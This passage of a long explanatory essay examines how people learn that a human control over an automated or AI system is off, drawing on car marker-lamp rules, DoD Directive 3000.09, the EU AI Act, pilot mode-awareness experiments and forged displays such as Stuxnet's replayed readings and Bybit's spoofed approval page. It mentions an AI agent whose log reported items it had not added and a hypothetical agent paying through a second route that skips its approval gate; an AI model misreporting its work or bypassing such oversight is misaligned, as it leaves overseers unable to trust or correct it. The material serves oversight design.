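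- California issued an experimental permit, which California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024) limits to studying how other road users interact with the lamps. Motor1's *Mercedes' New Automated Driving Indicator Lights Are Genius. Here's Why* gives its initial term as two years, which would have ended around the start of 2026 unless the state renewed it.
- Nevada allows the lamps on production cars of model year 2026, until the state changes its law.
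- The UN has only drafts.

The UN drafts have become less strict. In June, *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a proposal from GTB, an international group of lighting experts, would have made front and rear lamps mandatory. GTB's September draft sets requirements only for lamps that manufacturers choose to fit, and includes a tentative statement that would let countries prohibit them.

Both drafts have the lamps come on automatically when the automated system is driving, and the June draft prohibits a manual switch. With a manual switch, a driver could mislead the police about whether the system was driving.

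The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes a different threat to the signal in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*. Several models he found in Chinese car showrooms had turquoise lights but only driver-support features, which require the driver to keep paying attention. If such cars show turquoise on the road, a police officer can't tell from the colour whether the person at the wheel may look away. The signal would then fail Degani and Heymann's check even if each lamp worked as its manufacturer intended.

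A September proposal would create a smaller ambiguity. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises a plan to let manufacturers combine the lamps with the direction indicators, which would turn off the turquoise light on the side where the car is signalling. A cyclist on that side, who probably has the most reason to care whether the system is driving, might see no turquoise light until the turn is over.

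*ADS Marker Lamps* reports that Mercedes-Benz's customer studies found high interest in the lamps and positive feedback, but this doesn't show that pedestrians interpret the lamps correctly.

### Weapons: "transparent feedback"

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as DoD Directive 3000.09, is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while semi-autonomous ones engage only targets that an operator has selected. For both, the interface must provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions. It must also be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly indicating which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. A Patriot crew would need this information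 to tell the system's two modes apart.

The directive doesn't define "transparent". The previous version, DoD (2012), required "traceable" feedback, which may mean that someone could trace a status message back to its cause. Neither word makes clear whether a status light must be driven by a sensor or may just repeat the last command, and neither requires an alert when the operator can no longer intervene.

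Before US forces field a new autonomous weapon, three senior officials must review it and verify that its interface meets these requirements. Some systems are exempt from the review, including those that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision, though the interface policy still covers them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

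Two other provisions bear on hidden states. The directive defines a failure as an "actual or perceived" loss of function, so it counts as a failure if a commander believes a weapon has stopped responding to commands, even if it hasn't. And when engineers change a weapon's software, testing must identify any new operating states, because designers can't build a display to show states they don't know about.

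### When nobody knows the state

The car regulation treats a driver as absent unless the driver's presence is confirmed. The ISO/IEC specification, which covers AI systems in general, similarly classes uncertain states as unsafe. It sets two conditions for a controllable system: the system can represent its states to a controller well enough to be controlled, and it can accept and execute the controller's instructions. An agent that obeys its stop button but gives no readable sign of its state meets only the second condition.

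ISO/IEC define observation as measuring or otherwise determining a state, which suggests they mean the actual state rather than the commanded one. But the specification recommends only that states be observable by "qualified stakeholders", and the methods it gives as examples are logs, debugging and breakpoints (which pause a program for inspection), all of them engineers' tools. A gate could therefore satisfy the recommendation even if the finance manager cannot tell whether it is on.

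If the invoice company treated a gate in an unknown state as disengaged, it would have to hold all large payments, or have the finance manager confirm each one by phone, until somebody had tested the gate.

This can look wasteful. In the earlier example, losing the gate on bank transfers cost the company €200,000 a year, or about €23 an hour. Suppose the gate's heartbeat stops, and in nineteen cases out of twenty the cause is a network fault that leaves the gate working. The expected loss from continuing to make payments is 0.05 × €23, or a little over €1 an hour, and delaying them may well cost more. On these averages, the company should keep making payments.

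But the averages don't hold if a fraudster can choose when the heartbeat stops. If large payments stop whenever the heartbeat does, he gains nothing by stopping it. The rule also delays payments to some suppliers whenever the network fails, so it needs a short grace period, like the car's 30 seconds, and a quick way to test the gate.

### The EU AI Act: oversight that must be possible

The AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but it probably would not class an agent that pays invoices that way. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU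 safety laws already cover. The European Commission's proposal for the amendments left the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged.

Suppose an employer uses a high-risk system to sort job applications, and a recruiter has to confirm each rejection. During a busy month, someone turns off this step in the settings, and the system keeps rejecting applicants.

Article 14 is mainly a duty on the provider, the company that developed the system. The provider must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

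- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and dysfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't require a signal when the recruiter loses one of these abilities. A lawyer could argue for one indirectly, on the grounds that the recruiter must be able to detect dysfunctions of the system, and a dead stop button is a dysfunction if the provider built the button into the system. The argument is weaker for oversight measures that the provider leaves to the employer to set up, which the article also permits. Even where the argument succeeds, a provider might answer that the recruiter could have found the setting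 in a menu.

Article 12 requires the system to allow automatic logging of events over its lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor its operation. Turning off the confirmation step might well be such an event, but the article doesn't list it.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Article 14 requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, border and asylum uses. Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified the results. If someone acted on a match and the log listed no verifiers for it, the log would show that the human control was off, but only after the fact.

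Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. The employer must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk as the Act defines it. An employer that learns its stop button does not work may well have to suspend the system. Whether anyone has to test the button depends largely on the provider's instructions.

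The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. That is short if the deployer checks for hidden failures once a year. If someone turned off the confirmation step in January and an audit discovered this in December, the deployer might already have lawfully deleted the log entries for the first months.

The Act requires that oversight be possible and that somebody be assigned to it, but it does not expressly require any indication that oversight is off. A European standard could add that requirement without a change in the law. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1. If the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that conform to the standard will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

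### The AI rules beside the older ones

| Rule | What must show | Who must see it | Command or actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft rule | Current mode, and a warning when the autopilot disengages | Each pilot | Switch position not accepted |
| UN Regulation 157 | A light while the system drives, usually a sound when it stops | The driver | The system's actual status |
| Draft UN rule on marker lamps | A turquoise light while the system drives | People outside | Actual, by automatic switching |
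| Directive 3000.09 | Status of the weapon | Trained operators | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Each state of the system (a recommendation) | Qualified stakeholders | Actual, by its definition of observation |
| EU AI Act | No specified signal that oversight is off | The people assigned to oversight must be able to monitor the system | Not specified |

Like the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.47, the aircraft and car rules require a signal when a specific event happens. An inspector can check compliance by disengaging the autopilot and listening for the warning. Under the AI Act, an inspector has to judge whether people could have overseen the system effectively, and inspectors may disagree about that.

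The older rules also cover cases of doubt, at least for cars: if the automation can't confirm that a driver is available, it hands over control or stops. The ISO/IEC standards include the principle but set no deadlines, and the AI Act's duty to suspend use applies only when someone has reason for concern. The car regulation lists each handover that the recorder must log, while the AI Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification.

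The variety of high-risk AI systems partly justifies the AI Act's vagueness. A regulator can specify a sound for large aircraft because their cockpits are similar and both pilots face forward. High-risk AI systems range from exam marking to border control, and a recruiter who looks at the system twice a week would gain little from an alarm. The Act could still require each provider to choose a signal without prescribing which one.

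None of these rules comes with a measurement of how many errors its displays prevent. The aircraft rule is typical. The FAA asked an advisory committee of experts to review it (FAA, 1997) and issued the revised version in 2006. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA knew of no business jet crashes related to these systems, but it knew of four incidents that "could just as easily have been accidents" and feared that growing complexity would make things worse. The incidents were a sensible reason to act, but they don't measure how much a distinct warning helps. Comparing accident rates before and after 2006 wouldn't measure that either, because aircraft and training changed in many other ways.

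The rules are therefore evidence of what experts concluded after accidents and near misses. Agreement between fields strengthens that evidence a little, but less than if experts in each field had reached their conclusions independently, because engineers read about accidents in other fields. The rules are better evidence that such displays are practical. Since at least 1978, US aircraft manufacturers have had to show the autopilot's mode by something other than a switch, so an AI provider could hardly claim that showing more than a saved setting is beyond the state of the art.

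## Experiments: do people notice that a control is off?

The calculation for visible failures was based on the assumption that someone sees a lamp change and acts on it within hours. The most useful tests of that assumption are flight simulator experiments, because an airline pilot's job includes keeping track of what the autopilot is doing.

### A signal that vanished

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), 20 airline pilots flew a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen already flew aircraft with this kind of automation and averaged about 1,000 hours' experience with it. The other six were finishing their training. Each pilot flew with an instructor, who played both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer sat behind them, introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did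 and said.

On the final descent, at about 3,000 feet, the observer switched off the glideslope, a radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the main display, but nothing lit up, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods didn't time this precisely. They concluded that "cueing by absence" may be a poor way to indicate a fault.

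In the simulator, the equivalent of the lamp went out in front of trained people, and some of them kept looking at the place where it had been. This weakens the case for a lamp that lights while the approval gate is engaged. In theory it was the safer of the two single lamps, but that advantage depends on someone checking when the lamp is dark.

The same pilots also forgot to switch modes on. To make the autopilot follow a new altitude or route, a pilot had to enter the target and then engage a mode that used it. Eleven times, a pilot entered the target and left out the second step. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. In most of these cases, the pilot typed the target on one panel and had to press the mode's button on another, and Sarter and Woods suspect that this separation contributed. A finance manager who types a new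 approval limit on one page and has to activate it on another could easily make the same mistake, and her screen would still show the new limit even though it wasn't active.

Many pilots also didn't know the automation well enough to recognise a wrong display. When describing how they would abort a take-off at low speed, 16 of the 20 didn't mention the need to disconnect the autothrottle, which would otherwise return the engines to take-off power. Only five could predict both main indications for the take-off run, and seven knew no way to disengage the automatic approach mode. In the debriefings, one pilot said they hadn't realised that they lacked this knowledge.

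In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew together their own experiments, incident reports and surveys. They concluded that crews generally discover the automation is doing something unexpected by noticing how the aircraft moves, rather than by reading the displays. They notice when it flies past the point where it should have begun to descend, or climbs through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be too little time to recover. In the invoice company, this is like discovering the problem from a bank statement with €40,000 missing.

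### Thirty to forty per cent

When an airliner's autopilot changes mode, the new mode's name appears at the top of the pilot's main display, and on Boeing aircraft a green box briefly surrounds it. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes a 2004 paper in which two Boeing researchers wrote that pilots miss 30–40% of these highlighted changes.

Writers on automation like this figure for its simplicity, but the quoted passage doesn't identify the experiment behind it or define detection. The figure plausibly comes from an eye-tracking study by Boeing with NASA and the University of Illinois, since Randall Mumaw worked on that study and co-wrote the 2004 paper. But this is an inference, and the figure is best treated as a manufacturer's rough estimate for its own displays.

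*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described the study's design when the analysis was just beginning. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour flight in a simulator while a device recorded where they looked. Three times during the flight, the experimenters put a false mode on the display to see whether the pilot would notice. They also repeated the vanishing glideslope.

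The results, published in 2007, showed that pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode display, and often missed automatic mode changes. Mumaw and Billman describe one event more closely in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. In cruise, the autopilot was in a mode called VNAV ALT and would not start down at the planned point unless the pilot changed it to VNAV PTH. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the mode display while it showed the wrong mode but did nothing about it. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and couldn't explain why it hadn't.

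So a brighter or closer indicator might not have helped at least nine of the sixteen pilots, because they had already looked at it. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the pilots may not have registered which of the similar modes it showed, or may not have known what that mode meant for the aircraft. These problems need different remedies, but a plainer label could help with both and is easy to change in software. For example, "Payments are going out without approval" is harder to misunderstand than "Approval policy: inactive".

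Eye-tracking can't establish which explanation is right, because a pilot can look at an instrument while thinking about or listening to something else. In a well-known experiment cited by Mumaw and Billman, people followed part of the action in a video, and nearly half of them missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Mumaw and Billman regard an appropriate action by the pilot as the best evidence of awareness, supplemented by verbal reports and questions about the system.

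In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 2007), twelve airline pilots flew landing approaches by setting the angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered a different mode, which controls the rate of descent, and the aircraft began to sink much too fast. Ten of the twelve didn't detect this before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path. Rosenkrans mentions a 1995 report of a simulator test in which 11 of 12 pilots deviated after mode changes they hadn't commanded, even though the display showed each change normally. The two descriptions are similar enough that they may refer to the same experiment.

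### What a missed signal does to the arithmetic

In the earlier formula for partly visible failures, c was the share of failures that show at once. These experiments suggest that c should instead be the share that somebody notices. Suppose every failure of the invoice company's stop button triggers a ten-second message, and the clerk misses 35% of these messages, the middle of Boeing's range. The missed failures then go undetected until the yearly test. With the same failure rate as before, one in ten years, the average unavailability is about 0.35 × 0.05, or 0.0175. The button is therefore out of order for more than six days a year on average, even though the display correctly reports every failure.

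A message that stays on the screen does much better, because the clerk gets another chance to notice it the next day. If she has a 65% chance of noticing it each day, independently of the day before, the average extra delay is about half a day, and the company is without a button for less than two hours a year. The chances are probably not independent, since a person who overlooked a banner on Monday may have stopped seeing that part of the screen. Still, the difference between six days and two hours is so large that the lasting message would do better even if this estimate were well off. The 35% chance of missing the message comes from busy cockpits and may be quite wrong for an office.

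### When the "on" signal goes missing

Web browsers have used cueing by absence with a far larger group than airline pilots. For years they showed a padlock or a similar mark when a connection was encrypted, and users were supposed to become suspicious when it was missing. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter and three colleagues (2007) asked 67 bank customers to carry out ordinary online banking tasks and removed the signs of safety one at a time. When they removed the browser's signs of a secure connection, no participant withheld their password. They then removed the site-authentication image, a picture chosen by the customer that the bank displayed at login to prove the site was genuine. Of the 25 participants who were using their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords.

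The second result is stronger evidence against an "on" lamp. A padlock is small, and many people may never have learned what it meant. But each customer had chosen the image personally, and its only purpose was to let them notice if it was missing.

The study can't distinguish people who failed to notice the gap from people who noticed it and carried on because they wanted to finish the task. The outcome for the bank was the same either way, but the two groups need different designs. A clearer signal helps the first group, while the second would need something that stops them. If the finance manager might ignore a dark lamp, holding the payments is better than adding a second lamp.

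Portnoff and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody's Watching Me?*, studied the opposite change, a light that comes on. Most laptops have a small light beside the camera that is meant to show when the camera is recording. When it came on, 45% of people doing a task on the computer noticed, compared with 5% of people who sat in front of the computer but were doing something else. With an indicator the researchers designed, the rates rose to 93% and 59%.

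A light that appears ought to be easier to notice than one that disappears, but people still missed it more often than not. So if a signal is small and off to one side, whether it appears or disappears matters less than one might think. The large improvement with the new indicator also shows that designers can reduce inattention. But about four in ten of the people who were busy with something else still missed the new indicator, and a clerk who supervises an AI agent will often be busy too.

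Together with the glideslope, these results suggest that the two kinds of signal suit different purposes. A steady "engaged" light is good evidence for someone who deliberately checks the gate before relying on it, but it is a poor way to alert someone who isn't checking. Software can easily detect a missing signal, so the design that fits both the theory and the experiments uses a timer to detect a missing heartbeat and turn on a red banner or a sound for the person.

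### Moving the signal to where people look

If pilots spend their time looking at speed and altitude, one remedy is to put the mode information there. An experiment at a British university tried this on a simulated Boeing 777 display. The display kept the mode names at the top but added a green border around each flight value that the automation was controlling. If the speed had no border, the pilot could see that the automation wasn't controlling it.

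The 20 participants were 12 qualified pilots and 8 aerospace engineering professionals. They watched five flight situations with both the old and the new display and had to call out changes of speed, altitude and mode. With the borders, their individual glances were shorter and they rated the workload lower. Their pupil size, another possible sign of mental effort, didn't differ reliably.

These results are encouraging, but they measure effort. The published results don't compare how many mode changes people caught with each display, although the experimenters recorded the participants' calls. A shorter glance might mean that people understood the display faster, or that they took less from it. The green borders also signal manual control by disappearing, the same method that failed with the glideslope. They may work better because the pilot is already looking at the number inside the border,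 but confirming that would require a count of missed changes.

The professional pilots in this experiment strongly opposed announcing mode changes by sound, though a sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere. In an experiment where other vehicles ran red lights, a timely sound helped drivers look quickly at the danger. The UN rule that a car must normally make a sound when automated lane keeping switches off has a similar rationale. But the drivers in that experiment had to notice a hazard outside the car, which is easier to recognise as a hazard than a change in who is steering.

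Sounds can fail too, even when they are loud and specific. Mumaw and Billman describe crashes in which a disoriented pilot kept pushing the nose down while the ground-proximity system called out "terrain, terrain", sometimes for as long as ten seconds. Stress narrows attention, and a person who is certain of one explanation can fail to take in evidence for another. An invoice clerk is rarely under that kind of stress, but she may be when she most needs the stop button.

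### People supervising AI agents

Experiments with AI agents have so far mostly tested whether people catch the agent's mistakes, rather than whether they notice that a control is off. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent browses the web while a person can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions.

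In the first study, employees of a large technology company who were familiar with such agents ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from an aquarium's annual passes.

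The one failure with the pizza order involved a participant who also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded that three items had gone into the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser, open in the panel beside the log, showed only two. The log displayed what the agent had reported doing, not the state of the cart. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island was misleading in the same way.

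The second study compared three ways of summarising what an agent had done. Participants judged whether the agent's answer to a finished task was right. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary that set out what the task required. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they often gave the reason that the agent's approach was reasonable.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Participants liked the interface and found errors faster with it (−0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right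 (0.85). With 12 participants these figures are imprecise, but the interface may have made people's mistakes harder to correct, which is a risk for status displays too.

None of this measured whether people would notice that their control had stopped working. The researchers counted errors in the agent's work, with the approval step and the other controls in place. A participant could score perfectly on that measure and still not notice if the approval step disappeared, particularly if the agent made no mistakes. This gap matters more because eight of the twelve participants in the first study wanted to leave the agent running and come back later. Someone who returns after an hour needs to see whether the approval step was on throughout, and would miss a message that appeared only briefly while they were away.

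The field study by Faas and colleagues comes closer to the question, apparently unintentionally. Over three months, eight university tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it affected students, so the team used it to update the assistant only once. For most of the term, then, the tutors' feedback had no effect on the system, which means that this control was disengaged by the strict definition used here.

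The tutors disliked not being able to see what their feedback achieved, and they were unsure whether it mattered. They valued new interface features that let them share examples with one another and choose which conversations to review, but they were still unsure whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for a missing link between an overseer's intervention and the system's behaviour.

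This is the closest these studies come to showing that people sensed oversight was off, but they didn't measure it directly. The researchers asked about the quality of the work, not whether the feedback was reaching the assistant. The tutors' doubt is also a weak sign that they noticed, because they might well have felt it even if the team had applied their feedback every week without showing them the results. If so, they couldn't tell whether the control was on, which is the problem a status display is supposed to solve.

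### More warnings, less attention

Anyone who proposes a new warning has to deal with habituation, the tendency to respond less to something that keeps recurring. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) showed computer security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. People habituated less to warnings that changed their appearance.

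A drop in brain activity may mean only that a person needs less effort to recognise a familiar warning, not that they are ignoring it. Evidence from everyday browsing is more mixed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to users. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites. For warnings about insecure connections, they clicked through about a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt conclude that warnings can work and that their design matters a great deal.

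The usual reply to the objection is that a warning should mark a change of state and be rare. An accurate warning at the invoice company would sound only four or five times a year, because the gate fails about once in ten years and staff bypass it four times a year. A finance manager who gets forty approval requests a day is likely to become habituated to them long before she learns to ignore the warning, provided the warning doesn't look like another request. In a study of air traffic controllers, people reacted more slowly to a plain sound used for several kinds of event than to an alert that identified the event.

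False alarms can spoil this calculation. If the network drops the gate's heartbeat once a week and each drop triggers the warning, the manager gets 52 false warnings a year and about four real ones. More than nine in ten are false, so she has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. A grace period before the warning might therefore do more to keep her paying attention than a louder sound.

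Airliners also show that marking changes isn't enough if the changes are frequent. According to Rosenkrans, the FAA's guidance recommends an extra cue, such as boxing or flashing for perhaps ten seconds, when a waiting mode takes over. Boeing's green box is such a cue, and pilots still missed about a third of the changes. Autopilots change mode many times in a normal flight, mostly as they should, so pilots may have learned that the box seldom requires them to act. A company would create the same habit if it announced every routine adjustment of the approval limit the same way as the loss of the gate.

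### Twelve pilots, or twenty

Most of these experiments are small, so even a striking proportion can be a very imprecise estimate. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, roughly the underlying rates that are compatible with each count.

| What people did | Count | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who missed a steep descent caused by the wrong mode | 10 of 12 | 52–98% |
| Pilots who didn't secure the right mode before the descent | 16 of 20 | 56–94% |
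| Bank customers who entered their password without the image | 23 of 25 | 74–99% |

Even the lower ends of these ranges are bad enough to rule out a display that relies on everyone noticing. But the ranges are far too wide to predict a rate for another group of pilots, let alone for people in other jobs, such as accountants. They also account only for chance, not for the experimenters' deliberate choice of difficult situations. Sarter and Woods, for example, built their scenario around problems that pilots had already reported.

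Taking part in an experiment can make people more careful or less careful. The participants who tested the green borders were told to call out every mode change, so they were probably more alert than a crew on an ordinary flight. Schechter and his colleagues found that people who played a role with a made-up account were less careful than those who used their own. An office worker has real money at stake but no experimenter in the room, and her gate may go years without failing, whereas pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong within the hour.

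A pilot may have seconds to notice a change, while an invoice clerk may have hours before the bank sends the money, which should make the clerk's task easier. But pilots learn to scan their instruments, and invoice clerks get no similar training for a settings page.

A direct test would not be hard to run. Participants would supervise an agent for a few sessions while doing other work, and the experimenters would disconnect the approval gate or the stop button partway through without telling them. Following Mumaw and Billman, they would record what participants did as well as where they looked, and ask afterwards what they had believed about the control. Different groups would get a lamp that goes out, a banner that appears, a sound, or no signal. The agent would need to work faultlessly after the disconnection, because otherwise participants might react to its errors, and the experiment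 would again be measuring error detection instead of whether people notice that a control is off.

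## Software status that can be faked or wrong, and how to secure it

A finance manager who carefully checks her screen every minute can still be misled if the screen is wrong. Unlike a wired lamp, which can only be lit or dark, a program can display anything, including a green "Engaged" status that is no longer connected to the approval gate.

### Four ways a status message goes wrong

Suppose the invoice company's screen shows "Gate engaged, limit €5,000" while large payments are leaving without approval. There are four main explanations:

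- The message is out of date. The gate crashed at 9:10, and the screen still shows the reply it received at 9:00.
- The message reports a setting instead of its effect. The limit really is €5,000, but the agent has a second route to the bank that doesn't pass through the gate.
- The message comes from the component that has failed. The gate's own program checks the gate, and one fault has disabled both.
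- Somebody has forged the message.

A measurement at the bank, such as a count of large payments with no matching approval, would reveal the problem in all four cases because it depends on where the money went. The count also reaches the manager through software, so it can be wrong too, but a fault in the gate is much less likely to affect it.

The value of a display depends on how often it is green when the gate is off. Say the gate is off 5% of the time, as with yearly tests, and the screen is always green when the gate is on. If the screen is also green in half the cases when the gate is off, then the chance that the gate is off behind a green screen is

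0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 0.026

The manager has learned very little, since the chance that human control was off was 5% before she looked. If the screen shows green only one time in a thousand when control is off, a green screen lowers that chance to about one in 19,000. But a competent forger makes the screen green every time, so she can't use it to detect forgery, even if it detects crashes reliably.

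### Normal readings at Natanz

Stuxnet is malicious software that damaged, or was meant to damage, the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, found two attacks in its code. During one of them, the control room screens would repeat 21 seconds of normal readings while the pressure in the centrifuges rose. The alarm software received the same readings, so it would have stayed silent.

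The plant's own control program kept running during this attack, but its commands had no effect, which matches the strict definition of a disengaged control. A heartbeat from the program would have continued as usual.

The other attack changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. Langner found that it only stopped the controller from updating the readings, though many writers believe that it also replayed recorded ones. He isn't sure that any screen at Natanz showed rotor speeds. If one did, it would have kept showing the last normal value, which would have looked healthy because the speed hardly varies in normal operation.

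The screens and alarms both depended on controllers that the attackers had taken over, so more screens would not have helped. The sound of the rotors didn't pass through the controllers. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard the rotors slow from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 if they had taken off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall.

The magazine Communications of the ACM describes the plant's operators as oblivious to the damage. Langner relies on the code and the plant's design, not on operators' accounts, and he notes that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The case is therefore good evidence that a false display of this kind can be built, but weaker evidence of how long it deceived anyone.

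### A camera light connected to the wrong signal

In 2008, a school district in Pennsylvania gave its students laptops with software that let officials take pictures through the camera. Over 18 months, officials took more than 30,000 pictures. The students' first sign of this was a green light beside the camera, which came on briefly with each picture, as intended.

Brocker and Checkoway (2014) showed in *iSeeYou* that an ordinary program could record video with the camera's indicator light off on the generation of cameras Apple used until roughly 2008. They did not test later models or make any claim about them.

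The webcam light seemed secure because it was part of the hardware. Brocker and Checkoway quote people on a hacking forum who wanted to spy through webcams and had concluded that nobody could disable the light. But Apple had connected it to a standby signal, which normally meant the camera was idle, and software could set the camera to keep running regardless of that signal. The light at Three Mile Island had a similar flaw.

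Brocker and Checkoway suggest three better connections:

- The light can share the power supply of the image sensor. Without power the sensor can't record, and with power the light is on.
- It can share the reset line, which keeps the sensor inactive between recordings. The computer then has to set the sensor up again each time, which causes a slight delay.
- It can respond to the signals that accompany each picture as it leaves the sensor. This is closest to the event itself, but software can often change the meaning of those signals too, so the designer could repeat the original mistake.

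A light on the power supply proves that the sensor has power. But the bulb can fail, and the experiments with camera lights found that people may not notice the light.

An indicator needn't be a separate light, though. Apple's MacBook Neo draws its camera light on the screen. According to heise's *MacBook Neo*, the MacBook Air and Pro have a separate light and a hardware link that prevents the camera from starting without it. Apple says it designed the Neo so that untrusted software can't use the camera without showing the light, even if that software controls the core of the operating system. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026) abandons an initial assumption that separate lights were much more secure.

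A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Apple's Camera Indicator Lights* (2026) asks what stops malicious software from painting over the dot. An on-screen light needs guarantees that the computer draws it and that nothing covers it. Apple's statement is a manufacturer's description of its own design, and it addresses both guarantees only if "visibly" means that nothing covers the dot.

For an approval gate, the equivalent of a power wire is whatever the bank requires before it moves money. The company could have the bank reject any payment above €5,000 that lacks a signature from a key on the finance manager's phone. The display could then check with the bank whether that rule is in force. A green light would still not prove that the manager reads what she signs, but the agent would have no other way to make these payments through that bank.

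### A second channel, and whether anyone uses it

A separate measuring channel measures real-world events by a path that the first display doesn't use. For the invoice company, this could be the bank's app on a phone that the agent can't access. If the app lists a €40,000 payment and the company's screen doesn't, something is wrong with the screen, the gate or both.

In February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although several people had to approve each transfer. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, the approvers' web page displayed a legitimate transaction while they were authorising a different one. The approval gate stayed on and held the transfer until the required people approved, so a status light for the gate would correctly have shown green.

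Bybit's approvers had a second channel because they signed on small hardware devices, but they didn't verify the full transaction details there. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends computing a fingerprint of the transaction on another secure computer and comparing it byte by byte with the one on the device.

Comparing the fingerprints by eye would catch a false web page, but it is a lot of work. A typical fingerprint is 64 characters long, so a finance manager with forty requests a day would have to compare 2,560 characters. She would soon check only the first few characters of each fingerprint. It would be more realistic to show the payee and the amount in plain words on the second device and have a program compare the fingerprints.

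The second channel must also be independent of the first, so two screens that read the same database count as one channel. When two independent channels disagree, the company can't tell from them alone which is right, so it should treat the gate as disengaged until someone finds out.

### A protected path between the person and the gate

A *trusted path* protects both what a person sees and what she presses. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a mechanism that lets a user communicate directly with a system's security functions. Only the user or those functions can activate it, and it "cannot be imitated by untrusted software".

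Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes how an app can ask a phone's user to confirm a message. A protected part of the phone displays the message, takes the answer and signs it. The signature is meant to be reliable even if an attacker controls the rest of the operating system.

The list of requirements in Android's *Protected confirmation implementation* shows how many ways there are to falsify a click:

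- No notification may cover the message, and the phone may not share the screen with another device.
- If the text doesn't fit on the screen in full, the phone must cancel the transaction.
- The buttons must ignore all input for at least one second, so that a tap meant for something else doesn't count as approval.
- If the phone uses a physical button, no component that the ordinary operating system controls may be able to send a signal down the button's wire.
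- If a phone call interrupts, the app must learn that the user made no choice.

A positive response to an Android confirmation prompt shows that the text was on the screen and that somebody pressed the button. Android's *ConfirmationPrompt* goes a bit far in saying that the response indicates "with high confidence" that the user has seen the text. The eye-tracking study of pilots found that people can look at a genuine display and still not act on it. The signature also can't establish whether the text describes the payment correctly, because the app supplies the text.

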